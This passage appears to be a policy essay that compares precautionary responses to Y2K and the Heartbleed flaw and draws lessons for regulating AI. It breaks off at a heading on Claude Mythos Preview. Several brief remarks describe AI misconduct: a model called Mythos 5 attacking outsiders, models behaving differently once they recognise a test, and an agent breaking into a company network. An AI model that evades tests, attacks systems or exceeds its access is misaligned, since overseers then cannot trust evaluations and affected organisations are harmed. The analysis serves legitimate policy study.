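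In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* reported, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A company may therefore pause without having promised to, but it can then also resume whenever it likes.

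Finally, a trigger does nothing unless it obliges someone to act. In *AI*, a newsletter post summarising New York Times reporting, Parekh (2026) describes governments that mostly debated and waited while companies policed themselves. Two members of Congress from different parties drafted a bill in April 2026 to require safety tests, but it had made no progress five months later. A bill to require a kill switch, filed after the Hugging Face attack, failed to attract enough interest. Everyone could see the signal, but no law required a response. One remedy is to make the response automatic unless a named official cancels it and publishes the reasons, so that someone has to defend a decision to do nothing.

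### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends a measure on a fixed day unless somebody renews it. Winter and Bullock say that regulatory regimes are stickier than people expect, and an expiry date protects against this common problem. It can also make a measure easier to pass, because opponents know they will get another chance to argue. And it gives supporters a reason to collect evidence before that date.

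Critics of expiry dates object that legislatures renew temporary rules by habit, or let them lapse when people still need them, and both do happen. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks in 2001, gave several surveillance powers an expiry date at the end of 2005. Congress made most of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the others until 2020, when they lapsed. In July 2023 a federal programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists ended because the Senate didn't vote in time, although the House had voted almost unanimously to renew it.

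The regulator can compare the two problems. Its temporary block had an expected cost of 2.3 + 2.7s, where s is the chance that the block stays in place after the alarm has proved false. If an expiry date lowers s from one half to zero, it saves 1.35 on average. But let v be the chance that the block lapses even though the danger is real. The regulator then loses 100 and saves only the 3 that it would have spent on keeping the block, for a net loss of 97. The danger is real in 10% of cases, so the expected loss from a lapse is 9.7v. The expiry date is worthwhile if

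9.7v < 1.35,

or if v is below about 14%. If the danger would do damage of 1,000 instead of 100, the limit falls to about 1.4%, and few legislatures are that reliable.

For very large harms, a review date is safer than an expiry date. Officials look at the evidence on the same day in either case, but a measure with a review date continues unless somebody ends it. A review is easier to ignore, though, so the law should require officials to publish a decision.

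For smaller harms, an expiry date works best if it falls soon after new evidence is due. If the laboratory will report in eight weeks, the regulator would have to renew a four-week hold before learning anything new, while people may forget about a one-year hold. Preferably, someone other than the person who imposed the measure should decide whether to renew it, since few officials like to admit that they raised a false alarm. Each renewal should also require a new case based on what people have learned since the last decision.

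A measure can also expire in stages. A ban on releasing a model could loosen after three months to allow release to vetted customers, and later be replaced by a duty to report incidents. If the legislature is deadlocked when the restrictions end, the public loses some protection, but the regulator still receives incident reports and can use them to decide whether to impose the ban again.

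## Y2K: repairing systems before a known deadline

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, needed no written trigger because everybody knew the date when the trouble was due. Many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 they might treat the year as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or mostly wasted money.

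### The two-digit year

Programmers in the 1960s left the "19" out of years because computer storage was expensive. In 1999, a program could calculate the age of somebody born in 1950 as 99 − 50 = 49. A year later, it would calculate 00 − 50 = −50. A program that sorted records by date would put the newest ones first, and one that checked expiry dates could reject a valid credit card.

Software had always contained mistakes, but the Y2K bug could affect a huge number of systems at about the same time. People worried especially about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, power stations and hospital equipment, because few owners knew which chips used dates.

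Some systems would fail before the deadline. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, was working for a bank in 1986 when his boss noticed that its new accounting software would start to fail in 1999, beginning with 180-day deposits. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) recalls that senior managers were furious because the board had already approved the software. The boss resigned, and the bank later spent a great deal of money fixing the problem.

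Serious work mostly began in the mid-1990s. The Canadian programmer Peter de Jager told Columbia Engineering that people laughed at him at first, even after he published a warning in a leading computer magazine in 1993. Many British government departments had been working on the problem since 1995, according to the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000). The US Congress held its first hearing in April 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*. Italy started its national programme only in January 1999, and an Italian official quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* said, "I'm afraid we're starting this a little late."

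H, the time until the harm, was known almost to the day. R, the time a response needs, ranged from a few minutes for resetting an office computer to several years for rewriting a bank's main software, so a bank had to start long before it could know how serious the problem was, while a small firm could wait.

### What the repairs cost

Nobody knows how much was spent on Y2K in total. The best-known figure is $500 billion worldwide, which the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) attributes to a Newsweek journalist. The research firm IDC estimated $320 billion, including $134 billion in the United States. Other estimates of American spending ranged from $100 billion to $225 billion.

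The official figure for Australia's Y2K spending was A$12 billion. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, uses this figure but suspects it is too high, because the federal government spent only about A$544 million and prepared more thoroughly than most of the country.

These totals include new computers that companies would have bought a year or two later anyway. Many organisations also listed all their systems for the first time, which helped them remove some. One region of the British customs service got rid of almost 60% of its local administrative systems. So even if the danger was small, not all of the money was wasted.

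### The case that most of the money was wasted

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, argued before the deadline that most organisations should "fix on failure". They would repair beforehand the systems that had to work continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation, and fix other faults as they appeared.

The break-even rule for blocking a release also works for checking a system in advance, except that the loss to count is only the extra damage from discovering a fault after it causes a failure. The cost of the repair itself drops out if it is the same either way. Suppose it costs $200 to check an office computer, there is a 10% chance of a fault, and a fault would waste $300 of somebody's time. The expected damage is $30, so the office should wait. If a check of an air traffic system costs $1 million and a failure would do $100 million of damage, the same 10% chance easily justifies the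 check. (These numbers are invented.)

Quiggin's main evidence comes from organisations that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. That month, the US Senate committee reported in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that half of small and medium-sized businesses had not addressed the problem. In September the committee still feared breakdowns in Italy, Russia and China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. The predicted breakdowns did not happen, and unprepared small firms and schools reopened in January 2000 with few problems.

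Quiggin also argues that the evidence was reassuring by early 1999 and decisive by mid-1999. Many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year, and their systems were already handling dates in 2000. The research firm Gartner had forecast that 35% of failures would happen during 1999, yet nobody reported a failure in a critical system. He concluded that the best estimate of critical-system failures in 2000 was zero.

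That goes slightly too far. Computerworld reported another Gartner forecast, in which 25% of problems would arise in the last quarter of 1999 and 55% during 2000, leaving at most 20% before October 1999. If 50 independent critical failures were coming, 10 should already have happened, and the chance of seeing none was about 1 in 22,000. If 10 were coming, only two should have happened, and the chance of seeing none was about 14%. A summer without critical failures was therefore strong evidence against a general collapse but much weaker evidence against a handful of serious failures.

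Companies also had good reasons to keep quiet about failures. Surveys before the deadline found that over 70% of companies had already had Y2K faults, and the public heard about almost none of them. Quiggin can fairly reply that this supports his view, since those companies evidently fixed the faults without much trouble.

### What Cambridge found before the deadline

Anderson's study is unusually useful because he finished it on 11 December 1999, before anybody knew the outcome. He sat on the committee that prepared Cambridge University for the date change. The university had over a hundred departments and about thirty colleges, which treated patients, ran particle accelerators and catered for students. Anderson thought this made the university a good sample of small and medium-sized organisations.

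In July 1998 he had given the university rough odds: 5% for serious national disruption, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours; 15% for lesser disruption within Britain; 60% for indirect harm from business failures abroad; and 20% for no measurable economic damage. He had also bought a secluded country house with a wood stove and a well, partly because of Y2K.

The departments reported their results early in 1999, and most systems worked. Most of the faulty ones needed only a manual date reset after New Year. Some of the others would print a wrong date that nobody used, and some were instruments that researchers had built and could repair at any time. A few systems, including some door locks and burglar alarms, needed replacing, but each had a workaround. For example, replacing a failed electronic lock with an ordinary one takes half an hour.

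Anderson concluded that none of the faults would have seriously disrupted the university even if everyone had ignored them until January. He thought that most of the effort had been wasted and that small business owners who did nothing were probably acting rationally.

But Cambridge also relied on software patches from manufacturers. Some systems would have failed without them, including all the major equipment affected, such as medical scanners. The manufacturers supplied the patches partly because customers would otherwise have sued them. Anderson still thought a large company might collapse, and he had heard rumours that a British bank was fooling itself about its readiness. So by early 1999 a careful organisation could know that its own small systems were fairly safe, but it couldn't infer that the banks' systems were safe too.

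### The case that the repairs prevented serious failures

In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Martyn Thomas (2017) argues that Y2K work prevented many serious failures, though his examples vary a lot in quality. He led Y2K work internationally for the consulting firm Deloitte and later audited the preparations of Britain's air traffic control service, so he saw evidence that outsiders didn't, but he also earned his living from the repairs.

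| Thomas's example | His source | How well it supports his case |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired | A newspaper, citing the defence ministry | Well, if the newspaper was right |
| A Swedish reactor shut down when operators set its clock to 2000 | A website about Y2K | Partly: a shutdown loses power but is not an accident |
| A fault would have disrupted BP's oil platforms | Thomas's own consultants | Weakly, because he doesn't say what the fault was |
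| A Chrysler car plant's security system locked the doors in a test | Chrysler's chairman | Well for the fault, less well for the danger |
| A tenth of Visa's card terminals rejected cards expiring after 1999 | Press reports | Well, though banks could stop issuing such cards for a while |
| Faults would have disabled steering and fire detection on ships | The same website about Y2K | Weakly without more detail |
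| A control system shut down an aluminium plant in 1996 | The International Y2K Cooperation Center | Not at all: it was a leap-year fault, and the account confuses the location |
| Fifteen reactors shut down in January 2000 | A news story no longer online | Doubtful |
| A hospital computer gave over 150 pregnant women wrong results from Down's syndrome tests | A British newspaper | Very well, if the newspaper was right |
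| The Pentagon lost satellite intelligence for two and a half hours | An online forum about computer risks | Against him in part, because a faulty repair caused it |

The claim about reactors is hard to reconcile with the Senate committee's list of failures, which includes minor faults in non-safety systems at seven nuclear plants. In his account of Visa, Thomas also gives the maximum fine for unprepared banks as £10,000 a month, but the newspaper he quotes gives £100,000.

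Most of the other failures Thomas lists were nuisances, such as a video shop charging a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. The Senate committee's list includes many of the same incidents, but this is weak confirmation because both lists rely heavily on news reports. The committee could not verify each incident or be sure that Y2K had caused it.

The Down's syndrome tests are the most worrying example, because fixing on failure would not have worked. The computer got the women's dates of birth wrong from January 2000, so it told women at high risk that they needed no more tests. According to Thomas, nobody discovered the mistake until a health visitor noticed that an unusual number of babies had Down's syndrome. Fixing on failure requires somebody to notice the failure before it does much harm, and a wrong number in a medical report may not be as obvious as a locked door.

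Thomas also explains why late starters did well. In 1996 repairs to the software on large business computers cost $1 to $2 per line, and people expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 because programmers were scarce. Instead, automatic tools reduced it to a few cents. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the World Bank funded and the United Nations supported, adds that early starters had found out which kinds of equipment were at risk, so others didn't have to repeat their tests.

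Italy had made some preparations. Thomas cites IDC figures that put its Y2K spending in 1999 at $2.5 billion, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States.

Quiggin had already replied to the argument that countries that started late were protected by other countries' work. If engineers really had to check huge numbers of individual devices, then one country's checks couldn't have protected another. And if they could have, he asks why Australia didn't wait as Italy did.

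The reply is a good answer to the claim that every device needed checking, but it is weaker for shared software, which a supplier can repair once for every customer. Not everyone could have waited, because somebody had to pay for the tools and tests that made waiting cheap. Australia might have saved money by starting later on its less important systems. But in 1996 the experts expected repairs to become more expensive, so a country that saved money by waiting would have done so through luck as well as good judgment.

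By 2017 the two sides disagreed less than they seem to. Thomas accepts that consultants and suppliers exaggerated the threat, and that systems depended on each other less than people had feared. Quiggin's blog post *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, describes the repair of large organisations' systems as a real success. Thomas and Quiggin still disagree about the other things people checked, which included microwave ovens.

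### Why a quiet New Year settles so little

After a successful repair, a system runs normally whether or not it ever had a serious fault. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a system had a serious fault, and that a repair would remove such a fault 95% of the time. When the repaired system works in January, the probability that it once had a serious fault falls only from 50% to 49%.

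An unrepaired system is much more informative than a repaired one. If it has a 50% chance of containing a serious fault, and such a fault would make it fail 90% of the time, then getting through January without a failure lowers the probability of a fault to 9%. This is why Quiggin's examples from Italy and small businesses matter more than any number of well-prepared banks that had no trouble.

But organisations that did nothing may have had less to lose, since those that relied most on computers tended to start first. Some late starters acted in the last few months of 1999, and others turned their clocks back or kept extra staff on duty. Quiggin answers that Italy was full of computers, and that the usual account of Y2K predicted the worst trouble in countries with older machines. That is a good answer for Italy but not for countries with few computers.

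The official records of failures are also poor. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had reported many there. The committee's own unverified list includes faults at more than 15% of small businesses in France. If that figure is right, small firms did have Y2K problems but coped with them. This would support waiting to fix systems until they failed, but not the claim that the problem was imaginary.

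Researchers could have made better comparisons. They could have matched firms that had repaired their systems with similar firms in the same industry that hadn't, and compared their losses in 2000. Or they could have kept copies of the old software, set the date forward, and recorded how often it failed and what the failures would have cost. This second method would have suited banks especially well, since no bank would deliberately leave its main system unrepaired. A central body could also have collected the results of tests that companies had already run.

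Governments did very little to evaluate their Y2K repairs afterwards. Australia's official account was 17 pages long and, according to Quiggin, contained no attempt to compare costs with benefits. The Senate committee judged that the American effort was justified, but it was assessing a programme it had promoted. Quiggin also had a reputation to defend, because he had publicly predicted that little would happen.

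### Blame, lawsuits and votes

Quiggin thinks the people deciding how much to spend had strong incentives to overspend. A manager who recommended fixing systems only after they failed would get little credit for saving money but a lot of blame if anything broke. A manager who had everything checked would be safe either way, because a quiet New Year would seem to prove that the checks had worked. The threat of lawsuits strengthened these incentives, since jurors could easily understand the fault and a complete repair was possible. Congress didn't pass a law to discourage frivolous Y2K lawsuits until July 1999.

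He believed that only English-speaking countries took Y2K so seriously, partly because of the threat of lawsuits. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's figures don't fit this well. The highest spending it found, adjusted for the number of automated systems, was $318 in Sweden, compared with $2 in Bulgaria. Dependence on computers seems to explain more of the difference than language or law, although the figures come from the Center, which wanted to show that the spending had been reasonable.

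Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with county-level votes in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, possibly because nobody can see how much worse a disaster would have been without the preparations. They estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

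Voters may not dislike preparedness. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports that in large national surveys, most Americans supported more spending on prevention and preferred it to relief. Ballot measures to pay for prevention were also as likely to pass as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may not hear about the spending. That would explain both sets of results, although people may find it easier to support prevention in a survey than to remember it at an election.

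Both accounts of incentives can be right, because they describe different people in different situations. Quiggin's account applies best when everyone knows about the danger, a recognised repair exists, and investigators could easily identify anyone who failed to make it. It fits even better if the person choosing the precautions is spending someone else's money. Healy and Malhotra's applies best when the danger is uncertain or distant, the work is hard to see, and the official may leave office before the benefit arrives.

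In 1986 the managers at Anderson's bank faced no pressure to prepare for Y2K, and the man who warned them left. By 1998 the deadline was close and newspapers were covering it constantly, so ignoring the problem could damage anyone's career. Similarly, officials may neglect preparation for AI risks for years, then approve almost any precaution after a frightening incident.

### Was the response reasonable?

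Repairing critical systems was a sensible bet. The British tax authority spent £30 million on Y2K, and the government estimated that a prolonged failure could have cost up to ten times as much. On those figures, the work was worthwhile if the chance of such a failure was above 10%. The estimate may have been too high, since the government was defending its own spending, but a tax system that relied on dates could easily have had a serious fault. The authority also couldn't leave repairs until something failed, because they might have taken years.

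The broader effort to check everything is much harder to defend. A good test of embedded chips would have been valuable because the results could have changed what thousands of organisations did. According to the Senate committee, experts in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2% to 3% of these chips to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. If governments had paid for those tests in 1997 and published the results, many owners could have stopped checking.

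Instead, organisations repeated the same enquiries and often learned nothing. Anderson describes hospitals all writing to the same equipment suppliers and getting evasive replies that seemed to come from lawyers. The British medical devices agency refused to set up a central information source because it couldn't verify every model. The US did better from October 1998, when a new law limited companies' liability for honest statements about Y2K.

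Acting on the reassuring evidence of early 1999 would have saved some of the money spent on Y2K, but probably not most of it. IDC put American spending in 1999 at $34 billion, about a quarter of its estimate for the whole effort, and some of that went on critical systems. Quiggin's advice could have saved most of the money only if people had followed it in 1997 or 1998, when the evidence was weaker.

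Most of the harms of acting and of waiting were reversible. A company could correct a wrong bill, and the money wasted on unnecessary checks did little lasting damage. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000 and the International Y2K Cooperation Center was due to close the next day, which is unusually prompt for emergency bodies. Some companies' restrictions on changing their computers lasted much longer, and a few hurried repairs caused new failures. The case for checking first was much stronger where harm would have been permanent, as with the pregnancy tests.

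### How AI differs

Engineers preparing for Y2K could count back from 1 January 2000 to work out when to start, and by March they could be fairly sure that the worst was over. AI risks have no known date, so a regulator worried about a dangerous model can't safely delay preparations until the last moment or treat one quiet year as proof that the danger has passed.

People also disagree about what the fault in AI systems is. Even after months of investigation, researchers still disagree about why Mythos 5 attacked outsiders. With Y2K, everyone understood why two-digit years could cause trouble, and an owner could often test a machine by changing its clock. *Y2K*, a forum post on the lessons for AI, suggests that this easy test may have been the decisive reason the world's repairs succeeded. No comparable test can show how next year's AI models will behave, and a model may behave differently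 when it recognises a test.

There is also no complete repair for a misbehaving AI model. A programmer who stored all four digits of the year fixed the Y2K fault in that system, and the fault couldn't adapt or return. Many programmers used a cheaper fix that only postponed the problem, such as treating 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019. An AI developer, however, can train a model to stop misbehaving in one test without knowing whether it will misbehave elsewhere, and the next model may have a different fault.

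People who answer a new AI warning by citing Y2K, as some did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, therefore need to say which part of the comparison they mean. Waiting to fix problems until they occur makes sense for AI mistakes that are small, obvious and easy to correct, such as a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. It makes little sense if nobody would notice the model's mistakes, or if the developer is about to publish its weights.

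## Heartbleed: responding to a flaw once it was disclosed

Computer owners had years of notice about Y2K, but the Heartbleed flaw became public in a single day, on 7 April 2014. It was in OpenSSL, free software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic, and it meant that anybody could have been reading the memory of those websites' servers for the previous two years. Nobody doubted that the danger was real, and a fix came out with the announcement. The hard decisions were when to tell people about the flaw and what to do about thefts that might already have happened.

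### What attackers could read

OpenSSL included a "heartbeat" feature, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. The faulty versions never checked that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim it was about 65,000 bytes long, and get back that byte plus whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. The attacker couldn't choose what came back but could ask again as often as they liked.

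Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, attacked their own services to see what would leak. According to Codenomicon's *The Heartbleed Bug*, they stole passwords, emails, business documents and the secret keys that a website uses to prove its identity. The attacks left nothing abnormal in the server logs, so a clean log could not show whether a server had been attacked. The company said it did not know whether anyone had already abused the flaw.

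Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the Week* (2014), a blog post from the day after the announcement, advised owners of vulnerable servers to assume that somebody had already attacked those servers. This was good advice for any site with something to protect. Even a small chance that a key had been stolen justified replacing it, because the work involved was minor compared with the harm a criminal could do by impersonating a bank.

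It took a few days longer to learn whether attackers could use the flaw to extract servers' secret keys. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, tested this, concluded that they couldn't, and invited the public to prove it wrong. Cloudflare's *Answering the Critical Question* (2014) reports that two people did so about nine hours later, one with 2.5 million requests and the other with about 100,000. Cloudflare's *The Heartbleed Aftermath* explains that the company's test server had carried little encrypted traffic, which made fragments of keys much less likely to turn up in the exposed memory. The test had not resembled real use, and Cloudflare learned of its mistake within a day because it had invited others to check the result.

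### Seventeen days of secrecy

Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, give this sequence of events.

| Date in 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 March | Neel Mehta of Google discovers the flaw, and Google patches its servers |
| 31 March | Cloudflare patches after a private warning |
| 1 April | Google tells the OpenSSL team |
| 2 April | Codenomicon discovers the flaw independently (its own website says 3 April) |
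| 3 April | Codenomicon tells Finland's national cyber security centre |
| 4 April | Akamai, another large carrier of web traffic, patches after a private warning |
| 6 April | OpenSSL tells several makers of Linux operating systems |
| 7 April | The Finnish centre tells OpenSSL, which publishes the fix and a warning |

Facebook also learned of the flaw early. Amazon's cloud service, Yahoo, Twitter, Cisco and Australia's computer emergency team did not, according to the Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure*. Google told OpenSSL that it had warned "some infrastructure providers" but would not name them publicly.

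OpenSSL had planned to keep the flaw secret until 9 April so that Linux distributors could prepare their updates. Early on 7 April, Red Hat, one of the distributors, emailed the others without describing the flaw, but offered to share the details privately. Debian, another distributor, did not reply in time. One of its developers wrote, in a message archived by Openwall (2014), that two days' notice was uncomfortably short but would probably have been enough.

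Then the Finnish report arrived, and OpenSSL published within hours. Kurt Seifried of Red Hat gave his understanding of the reason in an email the next day: if two groups had found the flaw separately, criminals probably had too, so it was better to warn everyone than to wait another two days (Seifried (2014), in *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*).

### Whether to wait or publish

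Criminals learn about a published flaw when everyone else does, and they can attack any site whose owner hasn't installed the fix. Waiting gives suppliers time to prepare, but anyone who already knows about the flaw can keep using it unopposed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two more days of preparation would have prevented $4 million of damage after the announcement, but a criminal who used the flaw during those two days would have done an extra $40 million of damage. Waiting would then have been better only if the chance of such an attack was below 4/40, or 10%.

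The second discovery should have raised OpenSSL's estimate of that chance considerably. The faulty version had been in use for about 737 days when Google found the flaw. If people had been finding it at a steady rate of about once every two years, the chance of a second discovery within the next 12 days was under 2%. Either more people had started looking in the right place or word had leaked, and both were reasons to stop waiting. If discoveries were now coming about every 12 days, the chance of another within two days was about 15%. Not every finder is a criminal, so these numbers alone made the decision close, but each supplier OpenSSL told might also leak the secret.

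Jussi Eronen of the Finnish centre thought OpenSSL should have kept quiet for longer, so that more sites could patch before the flaw became public. He admitted that telling more people makes leaks more likely. He also suggested telling suppliers only that something major was coming on 7 April, which would have let them get staff ready without revealing the flaw.

Google's 11-day wait before telling OpenSSL caused more anger. Willy Susilo, a computer scientist at the University of Wollongong, called it "very selfish". The security analyst Patrick Gray thought it perfectly reasonable for Google to fix its own servers first, and said that 11 days made little difference when the flaw had existed for two years. His argument is good if the daily danger was as low during the wait as it had been on average over the two years, but the second discovery of the flaw suggests the danger was rising.

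The order in which people learned of the flaw is harder to defend. Cloudflare patched its servers the day before Google told the OpenSSL team. Only that team could issue a fix for everybody, and anyone who knew about the flaw might have leaked it, so the team should have been among the first to know.

Nobody seems to have checked whether attacks were under way during the quiet period before disclosure. A commenter on Schneier's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014) pointed out that those who knew of the flaw could have recorded incoming traffic and looked for malformed heartbeat messages. This would have taken little effort, and evidence of attacks would have been a reason to publish at once.

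A government that finds a flaw may also want to keep it secret and use it for spying. Bloomberg reported that the US National Security Agency had known about Heartbleed for at least two years, which the agency denied. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, repeated the denial and listed the questions he would ask before letting an agency withhold a flaw (Daniel (2014), in *Heartbleed*). They include how likely somebody else is to discover it and whether the government would know if others were exploiting it, and both would have weighed against withholding Heartbleed.

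### How quickly people patched

Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24% and 55% of popular sites using HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, were vulnerable at first. The range is wide because many owners had installed the fix before anyone could count the vulnerable sites. The upper figure includes every site that supported heartbeats and ran an affected kind of server software. The lower figure includes only sites with other features that OpenSSL had introduced in the same version as the flaw.

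Owners of the largest sites patched their servers quickly. Only five of the 100 most popular sites were still vulnerable 22 hours after the announcement, and none of the top 500 were after 48 hours. Among HTTPS sites in the top million, 11.5% were still vulnerable after two days. The rate of patching fell sharply after about two weeks, and 3.1% of these sites were still vulnerable after almost two months. The true figures were probably slightly higher, because the researchers' scanner sometimes recorded a vulnerable server as safe.

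Graham (2014), in *300k vulnerable to Heartbleed two months later*, also found that patching had stalled. In a separate count, he found 600,000 vulnerable systems at the start, about 300,000 after one month and 309,197 after two, and concluded that people had stopped even trying to patch them.

Speed mattered because attackers also moved quickly. In recordings of traffic on several networks, Durumeric and colleagues found the first attempt to exploit the flaw 21.5 hours after the announcement. By the end of April they had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 machines. About two-thirds of the attempts came from two services that checked sites for the flaw, so the number of actual attacks was much lower. Seven sources successfully exploited the flaw, against 12 machines.

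The recordings contained no attempts to exploit the flaw before the announcement. This is strong evidence that nobody was scanning the internet for vulnerable servers during the recorded periods. It is much weaker evidence against a careful spy with a few chosen targets, who would have had little reason to touch those networks. The recordings also covered only a few of the flaw's first 20 months.

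The confirmed thefts came after the flaw was announced. CTV News' *CRA says 900 social insurance numbers taken in Heartbleed exploit* reports that somebody used Heartbleed to take the social insurance numbers of about 900 Canadian taxpayers over six hours. The tax agency had shut its online services on 8 April, the day after the announcement. About a week after the announcement, hackers reportedly used the flaw to break into an American hospital chain and reach the records of 4.5 million patients. Earlier thefts would have been far harder to discover, so these cases are weak evidence that publishing did more harm than secrecy.

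### Old keys on patched servers

Installing the fix stopped further leaks but did not protect a site whose key somebody had already copied. A site proves its identity with a certificate, a digital document that links its name to its key. To recover fully, the site's owner had to install the fix, get a new certificate with a new key, and have the old certificate revoked so that browsers would reject it.

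Most owners only installed the fix. Among sites still vulnerable after 48 hours, 73% of servers had the fix a month later, but only 10% of sites had a new certificate. Of the sites that replaced their certificates, 14% kept the same key, so the replacement gave them no protection, and only 19% revoked the old certificate. These sites were slower to respond, so their figures are worse than those for the web as a whole.

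In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues identified which of the million most popular sites had ever run a vulnerable version, a broader group that included sites that had patched at once. Three weeks after the announcement, owners had not replaced over 73% of the vulnerable certificates and had not revoked over 87%. After 16 weeks the figures had barely improved, to 70% and 86%. Revocations also dropped every weekend, although there was no reason to expect fewer attacks then.

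The researchers informally asked a few administrators why they had not replaced their certificates. Some said their servers held nothing sensitive, which may have been a good reason. Others thought new certificates were unimportant because they had patched quickly after the announcement. But the flaw had been exploitable for two years before the announcement, so patching within an hour would not have protected a key stolen in 2013.

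Revocation was also expensive for some companies. Browsers have to download lists of revoked certificates, and one issuer's list grew from 2 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes after Cloudflare revoked its customers' certificates. Cloudflare estimated the cost of the extra traffic at about $400,000 a month. Judging the response by the number of patched servers would have missed most of this unfinished work.

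### An email three weeks later

On 24 April Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet and found 588,686 machines still vulnerable. They set aside devices such as printers, which owners often couldn't fix, and a few other cases. They then looked up contacts for the remaining machines, about 150,000, and randomly divided the contacts into two groups. They emailed Group A on 28 April and Group B on 7 May. The emails included a list of the vulnerable machines and a link to repair instructions.

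| | Group A, already emailed | Group B, not yet emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Had begun patching after one day | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| Had begun patching after eight days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

After eight days, the share of contacts who had begun patching was 47% higher in Group A, which got the early email, than in the group that did not. The difference was 12.7 percentage points, or nearly 300 of the 2,308 contacts in Group A. Contacts were assigned to the groups at random, so the early email almost certainly caused the difference.

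The effect is surprising because Heartbleed had been in the news for weeks. All 17 people who answered a follow-up survey already knew about it and said their organisations had acted on it. They usually explained that they didn't directly control the machines that were still faulty or that their own checks had missed them. By then, these people needed to know which machines were still faulty more than they needed general publicity.

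The experiment can't show how many machines would have stayed vulnerable permanently without the email, because Group B caught up after getting its own message. About 57% of both groups eventually began patching, though this is a generous measure because fixing one machine on the list was enough to count. Heartbleed's fame may have made people more willing to act, so an email about an obscure flaw might have less effect. But the emails cost very little to send, and somebody could have sent them two weeks earlier.

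### Who paid for OpenSSL

Before Heartbleed, companies worldwide relied on OpenSSL and paid almost nothing towards it. Steve Marquess, who ran the project's foundation, told LinuxInsider that the foundation had received under $2,000 in donations the previous year, a typical amount. ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, calculated that this would buy about 20 hours a year of a good programmer's time to work on more than half a million lines of code. The foundation earned more from consulting, but that work tended to involve adding features rather than maintaining old code.

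Each company had little reason to pay, because it got the software free and would bear only a small part of the harm from a flaw. Even after Heartbleed, the project at first received only about $9,000, mostly from individuals. It had one full-time employee, and Marquess thought it needed half a dozen, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*.

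Larger sums came on 24 April 2014, when the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative to support essential free software. Thirteen companies, including Google and Microsoft, each promised $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in all. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and gave the project $550,000. The Open Source Security Foundation later replaced it. OpenSSL (2023) describes a commercial arm that sells support to companies and uses the income to fund development, so the project has not depended on donations alone.

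This money paid for preparedness after the disaster, and it's less clear that spending it earlier would have prevented Heartbleed. Durumeric and colleagues think a code review would probably have caught the flaw, but one of OpenSSL's core developers reviewed the change in 2011 and missed it. Better testing might have worked, since Codenomicon found the flaw while improving a testing tool.

### What carries over to AI

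Heartbleed was an easier case than most AI warnings. Anyone could confirm the flaw in minutes, everybody agreed on its cause, and the fix did little harm even on a server nobody would ever have attacked. When a fault is almost certain and fixing it does little harm, there is no reason to wait for better evidence. By contrast, the regulator deciding about a model that attacked a machine in a test faces a 10% chance that the danger is real and has no patch, and blocking the model would cost $5 million.

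The problem of a second discovery does carry over to AI. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model can withhold the model while others prepare, but this helps only until a competitor builds one with the same ability. The developer should therefore track competitors' progress and plan for ending the quiet period early. Software flaws may also stay secret for less time now that models such as Claude Mythos Preview can find them.

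Investigators of an AI incident should also ask what remains compromised after the immediate fix, as stolen keys did after the Heartbleed patch. If an agent breaks into a company's network, cutting off its access is like installing the patch. The company still has to replace every password the agent could have read and check any code it could have changed, even if there is no sign that it did either.

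Email warnings like those sent about Heartbleed would be harder to send for a faulty AI model. Durumeric and colleagues could find vulnerable servers by scanning the internet, but nobody can scan for every hospital or bank that has built a faulty model into its internal systems. A developer that sells access to the model can write to its customers, but once it has published the weights, it has no list of the people using them unless they have registered.

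## Claude Mythos Preview: responding to an AI capability warning in 2026

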